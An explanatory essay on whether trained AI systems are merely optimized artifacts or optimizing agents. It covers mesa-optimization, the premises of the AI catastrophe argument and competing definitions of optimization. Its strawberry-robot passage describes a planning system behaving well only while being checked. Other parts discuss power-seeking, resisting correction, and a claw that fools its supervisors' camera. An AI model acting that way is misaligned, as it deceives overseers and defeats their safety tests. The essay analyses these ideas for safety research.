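# Optimized artifacts and optimizing agents in arguments about AI danger

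## Being shaped by a search and doing a search

An optimization process is any process that moves something toward higher scores on some measure, such as natural selection or the training of an AI system. An optimized artifact is a thing whose form such a process selected or adjusted, whether or not it searches for anything itself. An optimizing agent is a system that itself searches or steers toward a target, and changes its actions when something blocks its progress. Today's AI systems are optimized artifacts. Some well-known arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on these systems, or their successors, also being optimizing agents, which is a separate question.

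A delivery firm might send two vans from a depot to a hospital. For the first, an office computer compares 5,000 routes through the town, finds that the quickest crosses the old bridge and takes 22 minutes, and prints that route on a card for the driver. The second van carries a navigation program that, every few seconds, compares the routes still open from the van's position and displays the next turn of the quickest. On an ordinary morning both drivers get the same turns in the same order, so a passenger could not tell from the directions alone which van she was in.

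Then the city closes the bridge. The route on the card still crosses it. The navigation program drops every route that uses the bridge, compares the rest, and sends its van by the ring road, which takes 27 minutes. If the office computer had compared five million routes instead of five thousand, the card might have saved another minute, but it would have been just as useless once the bridge closed. The card is only an optimized artifact. The navigation program is also an optimizing agent, though a very limited one. It counts as an optimized artifact because its programmers tested and adjusted it before they sold it.

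Some systems fall in between. The office could print a thick booklet with an entry for every road that might close, and the booklet would match the navigation program until something happened that had no entry. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument for existential risk, Grace (2022) imagines a similar machine built from a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably, but she argues that nobody should expect it to find strange new ways to do so, because no process inside it is working out how to get a tidy house. She also describes a range of systems that keep a room at 68 degrees, from an ordinary thermostat to a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to maintain the temperature.

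### Training as a search over weights

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the signals from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds them up, applies a simple fixed function and passes the result on. A forward pass is one run from input to output, with no written steps in between. For example, a photograph goes in and the word "cat" or "dog" comes out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written by more than 100 experts, describes how the first layers of an image network may detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. Training produces these features without programmers writing them in.

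Training needs a training objective, a formula that scores the network's outputs. Often the score is a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. Gradient descent is the usual way to bring the loss down. For every weight it calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply; then it shifts all the weights a little in the direction that helps, and repeats:

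w_new = w_old − η · ∇L(w_old)

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is a small step size.

A toy network with a single weight shows how this works. The network multiplies its input by w, and the training data contain one example, in which the input is 2 and the correct output is 6. With w = 1, the output is 2 and the loss, measured as squared error, is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so w should increase, and with η = 0.05 it moves to 1.8. The output is then 3.6 and the loss 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero. A large language model has billions of weights, but it is trained by the same kind of procedure.

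In this sense, training is a search over weights. Gradient descent moves from one setting of the weights to a slightly better neighbour, using the slope to identify which neighbours are better. Computer scientists call this local search. It does not compare thousands of finished networks and choose the best, as the office computer does with routes.

Reinforcement learning trains a network with rewards for what it does instead of a list of right answers. The network produces an action or a text, and a person, a learned scoring model or an automatic check assigns the reward. Training then adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Developers of language models usually apply reinforcement learning after pre-training, a longer stage in which the network learns to predict text from a very large collection of examples. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds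 of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The reinforcement learning that follows may use human preferences, or tasks such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the result.

The weights stay fixed after training, and a forward pass does not calculate the training objective. Training corresponds to the computer in the office, and even a long and expensive run of that computer does not settle whether its product resembles the card or the navigation program. The system people use may also contain more than the network. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a scaffold, the program around a model, can feed the model's outputs back to it, give it tools and let it act repeatedly. The system could compare plans in these ways even if no single forward pass does.

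### What a system is optimized to do, and what it optimizes for

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the vocabulary for much later writing on the subject. It distinguishes a system's purpose, which is the job that training or some other process fitted it to do, from its goal, which is whatever the system itself optimizes for. Every trained network has a purpose in this sense, but it has a goal only if it is an optimizer. To count as one, the system must internally search through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Other writers have proposed looser tests. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), a popular account of the same ideas, gives a cat and dog classifier as an example of a network that is not an optimizer.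 Gradient descent has made the classifier good at telling cats from dogs, but the classifier does not evaluate other methods, such as emailing the American Kennel Club, to see whether they would work better.

Suppose the delivery firm instead trains a neural network to direct its vans and scores it by arrival time. The base optimizer is the process that searches for the network, here gradient descent. Its objective is the training objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. If the trained network compares routes internally before it picks a turn, it is a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself runs an optimization process. The measure by which it ranks the routes is its mesa-objective.

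The firm's programmers wrote the arrival-time formula, but they didn't write the mesa-objective, which is whatever internal measure gave good results in training. It could be distance. In a town where the shortest route is always the quickest, a network that minimized distance would get a perfect score. After a new motorway made a longer route quicker, the network would still be good at finding the shortest route, but it would send the vans down a slower road. The firm might equally have got a network that contains only learned reactions to familiar streets, and such a network has no mesa-objective.

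The prefix "mesa" comes from Greek and is meant as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer is one level above the training process, and a mesa-optimizer is one level below it. Hubinger and colleagues state that the mesa-optimizer is the whole trained network, considered as an algorithm, rather than a small agent somewhere inside it.

It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it is doing a search or was only shaped by one. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger described two models that give identical results throughout training, one with an internal objective and one made of many heuristics (rules of thumb). He said their behaviour in training cannot distinguish them, yet they may behave very differently in conditions that training did not cover. That is the argument for examining a model's internals. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had called their work speculative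 and warned that researchers would struggle to establish whether any given model was a mesa-optimizer, since interpretability tools were limited and "optimizer" had no precise general definition.

### The argument for catastrophe in five premises

Writers have laid out the case for an AI catastrophe in several ways. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six premises and Grace three steps, while Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, restate it in terms of how developers train neural networks. With the training process and the trained system kept apart, the core of it comes to this:

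1. Developers shape AI systems by strong optimization, and they will apply more of it. (Training process.)
2. Some of the resulting systems are themselves strong optimizers: they work toward a target and find another way when one way fails. (Trained system.)
3. The target is not the one people intended. (Both: the training objective may misstate the intention, or the trained system may acquire a target other than the training objective.)
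4. For most targets, gaining resources and resisting correction are useful subgoals, and the systems pursue them. (Trained system.)
5. People lose control of the systems for good, with catastrophic results. (Trained system, and the world it acts in.)

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, but because it is so obviously true, readers may accept premise 2 without the separate support it needs. The more careful authors try to supply that support. Carlsmith specifies that the systems he is worried about have "agentic planning", meaning that they make and carry out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. He then asks how likely it is that people will be able to build such systems and will want to. In a footnote, he adds that by "intelligence" he means skill at things like planning, learning and communicating, not a broader notion such as "optimization power".

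Ngo and colleagues complain that most earlier versions of the argument relied on abstract concepts with no grounding in modern machine learning. Their own version of premise 2 concerns networks that consistently choose behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. PlaNet is a clear case. It generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, estimates the reward and refines its plan accordingly. But PlaNet's designers built that procedure in. Ngo and colleagues called it "an important open question" how far networks plan implicitly when they are trained on reward without such a procedure.

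Grace finds a further weakness. Economic pressure may well favour systems that are "goal-directed" in the sense that a customer can give them a task and get it done. But in her analysis, something closer to utility maximization makes most goals deadly. A utility maximizer always takes the action that does best by one fixed measure of value. An argument that relies on this extreme property has a gap if it establishes only the milder one. She thinks such gaps can perhaps be filled, but she does not know what fills them.

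Premise 3 mixes two kinds of failure, which Ngo and colleagues illustrate separately with two small experiments. In the first, human supervisors rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and the system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping. The reward did not match what the supervisors meant. In the second, an agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which took one key, and during training there were always more boxes than keys. When tested with more keys than boxes, the agent kept gathering keys it had no use for. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned the wrong behaviour from it. Neither result shows that the system was searching internally. In the second experiment, for example, a learned habit of picking up keys would produce the same behaviour.

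Premise 4 rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that a wide range of goals share the same useful subgoals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this idea conflates several claims of increasing strength. It is easy to grant that power would help many agents reach their goals. It is a stronger claim that they will pursue power, and a much stronger one that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other things. He mentions in passing that many existing arguments that agents will pursue power because it is useful assume agents that have goals and optimize them. To the extent that premise 4 relies on such arguments, doubts about premise 2 also apply to it.

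On the subgoal of resisting correction, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly finds that the inference from "self-preservation is useful" to catastrophic resistance needs substantial additional assumptions. These criticisms show that the premise is unproven, not that it is false. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes this point about Thorstad's earlier work, and agrees that nobody has yet given a satisfactory general formalization of the claim. It adds that the argument requires that developers could not be very confident, before first deploying a new agent, that they had trained out any tendency to seek power, so the argument still depends on the training process.

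For premise 5, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It judged, based on evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

### Why the distinction matters short of certainty

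Carlsmith takes the argument seriously but does not think its conclusion is likely. In April 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to over 10%. He gives each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones hold, then multiplies them, so the result is sensitive to every step. For illustration, if each of the five premises above had a 90% chance, the whole argument would have about a 59% chance. Lowering premise 2 alone to 30% would reduce that to about 20%. A confident prediction of doom based on this argument therefore requires premise 2 to be close to certain, and the strength of training does not make it so. Even if the probability is low, other dangers from AI would remain, including some that don't require a planner.

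Hubinger and colleagues point out that if developers could reliably keep trained systems from becoming optimizers, a somewhat flawed training objective might be tolerable in more situations, because the system might never push that objective to a harmful extreme. If developers cannot do this, they have to worry about the mesa-objective as well as the training objective.

The answer also affects how much a safety test can show. Astral Codex Ten describes a strawberry-picking robot that has learned to throw strawberries at the brightest object it can see, because in training that was a metal bucket in the sun. The programmers then test it at night, next to a streetlight. If the robot is a collection of trained reflexes, it throws the strawberries at the streetlight and the programmers correct the fault. If it makes plans and takes into account that it is still in training, it might put the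 strawberries in the bucket for as long as anyone is checking. Passing the test would therefore be reassuring about a robot that runs on reflexes, but very little evidence that a planning robot is safe.

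## Defining an optimizer by its results or by its inner workings

To find out whether the strawberry robot plans or only reacts, a tester first needs to know what counts as optimizing. Some writers call a system an optimizer if the world ends up unusually high on some scale because of it. Others call it an optimizer if it internally compares options before it acts. Both definitions count a chess program as an optimizer, but they can disagree about a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than an open neck would, yet does nothing people would ordinarily call optimizing.

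### Counting results in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to measure optimization by the smallness of the target that a process hits. The measure needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a way of measuring the space of outcomes, which in the simplest case means counting them. One takes the outcome that the process reached, counts every outcome that ranks at least as high, and divides by the total. Optimization power, in bits, is then

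OP = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose there are 1,000,000 routes from the depot to the hospital, and the delivery van takes the 1,000th fastest. The share of routes at least as fast is 1 in 1,000, and −log₂(0.001) is about 9.97, so the route scores about 10 bits. Each further bit halves that share. The fastest route would score about 20 bits.

If someone ranks the routes by scenery instead, the same route might come 600,000th and score only 0.7 bits. The baseline matters just as much. Counting routes equally amounts to assuming that an unguided driver would draw one out of a hat, and people who know the town don't drive like that. If half of them would take a route at least this quick without any help, the share is 0.5 and the score falls to 1 bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore replaces the count with a default probability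 distribution, which gives the chance of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some standard action:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, by default)

Under this version, the second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits. An action's power is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, also measures the change from one state to another. If more heads are better, three heads in three coin flips score 3 bits, while two heads score 1 bit, because half of the eight possible sequences contain at least two. Going from two heads to three scores the difference, 2 bits. Altair accepts that there is not always an objective baseline. He imagines space probes that land all over a foggy planet, roll a long way and gather in a few spots. This would surprise anyone who expected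 them to stay where they landed, but hardly anyone who knew that the planet had craters.

Some of his readers found this dependence on knowledge hard to accept. One objected that for an observer who knew everything, nothing would ever be an optimizer. Altair answered that the bits measure how much optimization occurs, relative to what one would expect without it, but do not define optimization. He would define it more simply, as a system's state moving up an ordering.

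The formula also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three equally likely outcomes scores about 0.6 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this with utilities, numbers for how good each outcome is. One proposed measure depends on how bad the worst listed outcome is, even if that outcome has no chance of happening, and the paper leaves the problem open.

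The score measures the outcome, however, and this is the main difficulty in using it to tell artifacts from agents. On an ordinary morning, the printed card and the navigation program send their vans the same way, so both get the same number of bits. Yudkowsky himself says that one can call a Toyota Corolla an "optimized" object because it is so useful. He also observes that the chess program Deep Blue looks different depending on whose work one counts. Its programmers optimized once, when they wrote it, but the program has to optimize every game separately. The bit count does not determine which description to use, and this ambiguity matters when arguments about catastrophe use the term "optimization power".

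A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave a blunter example, in which one button produces the best possible world and the button beside it produces a taco. Pressing the first would demonstrate far more optimization power than pressing the second, although both are equally easy to press.

### The bottle cap, the liver and the Go player

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan uses a bottle cap as a counterexample to a family of definitions by results. Under these definitions, a system optimizes for a goal if the goal's value is higher than it would be if the system did not exist or had been randomly scrambled. The cap qualifies because the water in the bottle would evaporate or spill without it. But the cap is only a rigid object, and whoever designed it did the optimizing.

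Yudkowsky answers this case by not speaking of optimization when a better description makes it unnecessary. If a coin always lands heads, for example, we don't need to add that it wants to. Similarly, "a rigid disc that fits the neck" accounts for everything a bottle cap does. He says explicitly that this condition concerns the observer's knowledge more than the physical system. A sufficiently powerful mind might predict human brains as people predict machinery, and would then not need to treat humans as optimizers.

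Filan was uneasy with that solution because he thought a program that falls short of the best result in complicated ways should still count as an optimizer, even if someone can predict it from its source code. He also had a second counterexample that the solution does not address. His liver is a complicated organ with no short description, and if it stopped working, he could not earn money and his bank balance would be much lower. By the test of absence or scrambling, his liver therefore optimizes his bank balance, but it is far more sensible to call it an organ that breaks down waste products and makes proteins.

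The cap and the liver are products of optimization, but Filan did not think the test could detect that either. Without the Earth's crust there would be no Holiday Inns, yet nobody made the crust in order to have more of them. So comparing what happens with and without a thing also fails to define an optimized artifact. Identifying one requires knowing which process selected or adjusted the thing, and by what measure.

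These examples pass the test without being optimizers, and Filan later constructed an optimizer that fails it. He borrowed the idea from Frankfurt cases in moral philosophy, in which a person freely does something that a hidden device would otherwise have forced her to do. Filan imagines that he is playing Go fairly well, picturing the results of various moves and choosing those that make a win more likely. The Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him without his knowledge, ready to take over if he vanishes or starts to play badly. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances, so the test implies that he is optimizing to lose.

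The score in bits depends on the baseline, as in this example with invented numbers. If the baseline is a random player who would win this game once in a hundred attempts, Filan's win scores about 6.6 bits. If the baseline is what would happen without Filan, and Shin would win 99 times in a hundred, the same moves and win score about 0.01 bits.

In a reply to Filan, a reader suggested that the case shows only that he has a different goal, such as winning by himself. The reader recognized that this reasoning could describe anybody as optimizing very hard for exactly what they are doing, and so proposed allowing only simple goals. That restriction doesn't solve the problem of agents with mistaken beliefs. A woman who loves paintings might press a button every day because everyone has assured her that it creates paintings, when it actually destroys them. If we defined her goal by the actual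 results, it would be to destroy paintings. To avoid this conclusion, we have to know what she believes, which is part of her inner workings.

### Systems that return to their target

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, also defines optimization by behaviour, but without comparing it to what would happen if the system were absent. An optimizing system, he says, tends to move toward a set of target configurations from any starting point within a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps moving toward the target set if something disturbs it along the way. A configuration is an arrangement of all the system's parts, including both whatever does the work and whatever the work is done on. For instance, builders, bricks and building site together form an optimizing system. If somebody knocks down a wall of the half-built house, the builders put it up again.

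A program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)² is a very small example. Starting from an estimate of 1, with a step size of 0.05, it moves to 1.2, then to about 1.33 and 1.39, and on toward 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 2 while the program is running, the next step brings it back to 1.2, and it again approaches 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. This program recovers only if the new value is within its basin of attraction. With this step size, overwriting the estimate with 10 would send it to −186 and then further and further away.

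Flint describes such systems along three dimensions. Robustness is the range and size of the disturbances a system can absorb. Duality is how clearly one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it works on, which is easy for a robot moving a vase and impossible for a growing tree. Retargetability is whether a tiny change would produce an equally robust system with a different target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no tiny change would make a ball roll to a different valley.

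A ball in a valley counts as an optimizing system, because if someone pushes it up the slope, it rolls back to the bottom. If the system also includes a robot with the task of getting the ball to the bottom, the ball can get past a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it. Flint treats the difference between the two systems as one of degree. The bottle cap does not count, because the water starts inside the bottle and merely stays there, and a drop that gets out has no tendency to return. A person working for money within an economy forms an optimizing system, but Flint thinks asking whether the person's liver is the part that optimizes makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

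John Wentworth objected that the definition needs a starting state and a later state, but the problem of minimizing a function doesn't involve time. For example, a solver can minimize x² − 6x + 13 by setting its derivative, 2x − 6, to zero, which gives x = 3. The solver is optimizing in any normal sense of the word, even though it doesn't try candidates or improve on a poor estimate.

Flint replied that purely direct solutions are rare in practice. Direct methods for large systems of equations are often numerically unstable, so engineers use iterative ones, and even the quadratic formula needs a square root, which computers typically find by repeated correction. Wentworth pointed out that these corrections solve smaller problems within the main one and need not share its objective. Flint also conceded the central point that if one bit flips in the middle of a direct calculation, nothing corrects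 it and the error grows. His definition therefore does not match the ordinary meaning of "optimization", which he accepted because he wanted to understand processes that keep driving the world toward a target.

Another participant argued that the algebraic solver does count as an optimizing system if the computer's memory is treated as the system. Whatever number the answer register held at the start, it holds 3 at the end, which means many starting points lead to one target. The reply was that this would make every deterministic program with an output an optimizing system.

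The definition requires the target set to be smaller than the basin but doesn't specify how much smaller. In the discussion of Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), Adam Shimi asked whether a system would still qualify if its target left out just one possible state, and whether the ratio of the two sizes could measure the system's strength. Flint also considers relative size when he discusses the universe. Physics predicts that the universe will drift toward maximum disorder, but almost every possible arrangement of its matter is already close to that, so the target fills nearly the whole basin. He concludes that the universe is either not an optimizing system or an extremely weak one.

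A ratio is useful only if people agree on how to describe the possible states. One reader noted that anyone can add dummy variables to a description and have each step reset them to zero. This can make the basin arbitrarily large without changing the size of the target, so a trivial program looks like a very powerful optimizer. Requiring the simplest description might exclude such tricks, but the result would still depend on how simplicity is judged.

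Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, tried to make the idea precise in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. They call a pattern robust for some property within a set of surroundings if the grid eventually has that property whichever of those surroundings the pattern starts in. Their counterpart to the bottle cap is a block, which stays still. Their counterpart to the ball in a valley is an "eater", which absorbs small moving patterns and ends up alone on the board.

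They considered several ways to measure the size of a target, including the number of configurations in it and their complexity, and found none that was clearly correct. They also had to correct their initial claim that the empty board is an optimizing system, which they had made because small clumps of cells placed on it die out. Clumps also die out in the empty space around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would have qualified. The definition therefore needs some restriction on the size of the target, because otherwise almost anything would count as an optimizing system.

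In a review of Flint's essay, Vanessa Kosoy argued that its definition leaves out a property essential to AI. The definition is close to that of an attractor, a standard notion in the mathematics of changing systems, as Flint acknowledges. For Kosoy, an agent must also learn, meaning that it can steer toward an outcome in any of a class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without this condition, she wrote, "optimization risks" would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions from AI.

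### Looking for a search inside

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that searches among options using an objective it explicitly represents. They state that a system is not an optimizer merely because its behaviour maximizes something. Their example is a bottle cap, whose designer searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in a bottle, but which runs no search itself. Their sense of the word is still in use, for example in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026).

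Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, "behavioural objective", for the goal an observer would infer from what a system does. Arguably even a brick has one. A bottle cap's behavioural objective might be to do exactly what a bottle cap does, an uninformative goal that it achieves perfectly in every situation. An optimizer's behavioural objective is more likely to be informative, since the system systematically picks outputs according to its mesa-objective.

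That last step is an assumption, as they acknowledge in a footnote. They are ultimately worried about optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure for this, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Vladimir Mikulik, one of the co-authors, explained the choice further in a reply to Demski. He thought, with fairly low confidence, that a system that selects among options will still select something that scores well when it meets a very different input, whereas a system that steers without selecting seems more likely to stop working altogether. He would have preferred a distinction based purely on behaviour, since behaviour is what ultimately causes harm, but he and his co-authors had not managed to find one.

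Identifying an optimizer by its inner workings is also difficult, because very different mechanisms can do the same job. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) applies it to AI. Two systems may both head for cheese through different internal mechanisms, and a single system may contain several such mechanisms. This is a serious problem for detecting goal-directedness with a probe, a small model trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The paper also describes a hypothetical mouse that represents only "something yellow" but reliably finds cheese in the place where it lives. The mouse's goal then depends partly on its surroundings, so someone who examined only its internals would not learn that the goal involves cheese.

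A stricter reading of "search", which requires a system to generate candidate answers, also excludes some systems that find good answers. The algebraic solver has an explicit objective and finds the best answer every time, but it generates no candidates. The same is true of a network that has learned in advance to map situations directly to good answers, which researchers call amortised optimization.

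### Selection and control

Demski argues that the word "optimizer" covers two kinds of process, selection and control. A selection process can produce any of the options, or at least any it has time for, and it gets direct feedback on each. Trying one option does not change how good the others are, and only the final choice matters. The office computer that compares 5,000 routes is a clear case. A control process gets a single path through the world and steers as it goes, using partial information. Every action counts and may change which actions are available later. Demski's model case is a heat-seeking missile.

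The difference affects Yudkowsky's measure. For a selection process, the obvious baseline is an option picked at random from the same list. A missile flies only once, so to score its hit, somebody has to decide what else could have happened and how likely it was, and may have to infer what the missile was aiming at. The bit count is therefore fairly objective for selection but, in Demski's view, very subjective for control.

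Selection and control can also contain each other. A chess program is a controller, because it plays one game and cannot take back a move. To choose each move, however, it compares many possible continuations, so it contains a selection process. The navigation program in the delivery van does the same. According to Demski, this is the best way people know to build very powerful controllers, though he suspects that systems start to become agent-like before they contain a selection process. A guided missile, for example, may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by formulae. It would then have a model and an objective but no search, so it would not be an optimizer under Hubinger's definition.

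Demski could not find a sharp line between selection and control. Easy, perfect feedback on every option seems typical of selection, but a chess program's search relies on rough estimates of a position's value. His best candidate for the distinction was that selection is judged by its end result and control by every step along the way. Natural selection fits this awkwardly, because he regards it as obviously a selection process but its organisms live and die with each step. One reader added that natural selection can modify only what already exists, and that what evolves becomes part of the environment for whatever evolves next, so it fits most of Demski's criteria for selection badly. Demski ended by suggesting that selection and control may be ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system, and said that he was probably still somewhat confused.

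### The same cases under all four definitions

In the table, the bit column includes Yudkowsky's condition that no simpler description will do, and the recovery column applies Flint's definition. Flint classified the cap, the liver and the ball, and Demski classified the cap, the thermostat and the missile. Many of the other entries come from applying the definitions, whose authors might dispute some of the results.

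| Case and supposed target | Bits above a baseline | Recovery from disturbance | Internal search | Selection or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap: water stays in | Scores, but a simpler description will do | No | No | Neither |
| Liver: its owner earns money | Scores, with no simple description to exclude it | Person and economy, yes; for the liver alone, no answer | No | Control of body chemistry, not of income |
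| Thermostat: steady temperature | Scores; verdict depends on the observer's knowledge | Yes, with the room and heating | No | Control |
| Ball in a valley: reaches the bottom | Scores only if the observer doesn't expect it to roll there | Yes, weakly | No | Neither |
| Heat-seeking missile: hits its target | Yes, compared with an unguided rocket | Yes, within limits | No, if it steers by formulae | Control |
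| Bacterium: reaches sugar | Scores; verdict depends on the observer's knowledge | Yes | No | Control |
| Algebraic solver: finds the minimum | Yes, compared with a random guess | No | No | Control, as a limiting case |

The last entry for the solver is based on Demski's discussion of what happens to a search when testing an option becomes infeasible. The system then has to produce one good answer, perhaps using what it knows about the formula for the objective, and Demski classes this as pure control. That is a strained description of a few lines of algebra, but the solver is the case that the definitions handle worst, because it reliably produces the best answer and neither recovery nor search explains how.

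No case in the table gets a "yes" under the internal-search definition, which shows how narrow that definition is. A chess program would meet it, and so would the van's navigation program.

The bit measure cannot distinguish an artifact from an agent. It gives the printed card and the navigation program the same score for the same route, and Yudkowsky's extra condition separates them only relative to what somebody knows. The measure is still useful for showing how unlikely a result would otherwise have been, and it requires no access to the internals.

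Flint's definition does separate the two vans once the bridge closes, because only one of them still gets to the hospital by following its directions. But the definition also covers balls in valleys, so recovery alone does not establish that anything inside the system represents a goal. The test also depends on which disturbances the testers think of. The thick booklet of road closures would pass every trial for which it had an entry.

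Hubinger's criterion separates optimizers from other systems most sharply, and in principle an inspector could apply it without first seeing how a system responds to a change such as a bridge closing. But it requires a way to recognise search inside a trained network, and it excludes missiles and bacteria even though they steer toward things. Demski's division includes both search and steering but provides no exact test for either.

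Premise 2 of the catastrophe argument concerns systems that find another way when one way fails. An outsider can observe only the recovery, and search is one mechanism that could produce it in situations nobody prepared for. A system can have either without the other. The missile corrects its course without comparing plans, while a navigation program with a badly wrong map compares thousands of routes and may never reach the hospital.

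## Search done in advance and search done on the spot

The office computer worked out the directions in the delivery firm's booklet of road closures in advance, while the navigation program works out directions when the driver needs them. Many trained networks resemble a far better booklet that also gives sensible directions for closures nobody listed. Such a network does more than a bottle cap, but it isn't necessarily a planner.

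Beren Millidge offered terms for this difference in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), an essay he wrote at the AI safety company Conjecture. A direct optimizer computes the best response afresh for each new situation. An amortised optimizer uses a function, learned from many situations and their solutions, to go directly from a situation to an answer. It is called "amortised" because the large amount of work needed to collect the solutions and learn the function is spread over many later answers, each of which takes little extra work.

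### Solving a case and learning a function

Direct optimization can be written as

a*(s) = argmax over a of V(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is a possible action, V(s, a) measures how good that action would be, and "argmax" means the action with the highest V. The system must repeat this maximization for every new s.

Amortised optimization has two stages. In training, a developer finds

φ* = argmin over φ of the average of L(a_i, f_φ(s_i))

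Each s_i is a solved case and a_i is its known good answer. The function f_φ has adjustable numbers φ, such as the weights of a network, and L is the loss. After training, the answer to a new case is f_φ*(s), with no maximization over actions. Millidge wrote his formulas for a problem in Bayesian statistics. A reader found them confusing and suggested a simpler pair, which the formulas here closely follow.

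Finding square roots is a simple example. The direct method takes a number x and searches for the y that minimizes (y² − x)², starting again for each x. For the amortized method, someone collects three solved cases (the roots of 1, 4 and 9 are 1, 2 and 3) and fits the best straight line through them, which is roughly y = 0.857 + 0.245x. One multiplication and one addition then give an answer for any x. For 6 the line gives 2.33, close to the true root of 2.45, but for 100 it gives about 25, when the root is 10. More solved cases and a more flexible function would give good answers over a wider range, but calculating y from the line doesn't include checking whether y² is close to x.

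Millidge draws a similar contrast by imagining unlimited computing power. A direct optimizer would then find the best solution to the problem, whereas an amortised one would become a perfect model of the solutions in its data. He argues that we should therefore not expect a language model to produce a genuine textbook from 2100. The training data contain only people's guesses about such a book, and a better model of the data gives better imitations of those guesses. One reader replied that developers could also spend unlimited computing power on generating data. If those data included the harmful solutions a direct optimizer would find, the amortised system would learn them too.

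On safety, Millidge thinks a direct optimizer with enough computing time can act in ways arbitrarily far from its past behaviour. He thinks sudden jumps in ability are less likely in an amortised optimizer, because it is limited by how well its learned function generalizes. A reader objected that this treats tendencies of current networks as if they followed from the definition of amortised optimization, since almost any behaviour, including a dangerous plan, can be described as an answer that some dataset would contain.

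Many systems combine the two methods. People do too, according to Millidge, since they act largely on habit in familiar tasks and can plan when a task is new. A reader gave an example from language models, where developers can use a reward model, a network that scores answers, in either way. They can train the language model until its first answer tends to score well, which is amortised, or they can have it write many answers to each question and keep the highest-scoring one, which is direct and takes more computation for every question.

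### From a tree of moves to a single pass

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, and it shows how a search can become training data. Its network has two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible move, and the value estimates how the game will end. The network works together with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations selectively. Suppose a position offers three sensible moves, A, B and C. With invented numbers, the training goes like this:

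1. The network processes the position once. Its policy gives A 60%, B 30% and C 10%.
2. The search follows a line of play into the tree of continuations. At each position it favours moves that have led to good estimates so far, and moves that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the value, and the program updates its record for every move along that line.
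3. The program repeats this 800 times, the number that *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) gives for AlphaZero's training. Several moves deep, A turns out to lose a knight, so the search keeps going back to B. The final counts are 200 visits for A, 560 for B and 40 for C.
4. The program converts the counts into a target for the policy.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring the policy closer to that target, and the value closer to the actual result of the game.

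*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) gives the conversion in step 4 as

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) ÷ sum over all moves b of N(b)^(1/τ)

where N(a) is the number of visits to move a, and τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the target favours the most visited move. With τ = 1, the targets are 25%, 70% and 5%. With τ = 0.5, they are about 11%, 88% and 0.5%.

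The usual loss for step 5 is the cross-entropy, −Σ π(a) ln p(a), where p(a) is the policy's current probability for a move. With τ = 1, the original policy has a loss of about 1.09, and a policy that matched the target exactly would have a loss of about 0.75. After many such adjustments, the network gives a higher probability to moves like B in similar positions before any search. The next search then has a better starting point and produces better targets, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess.

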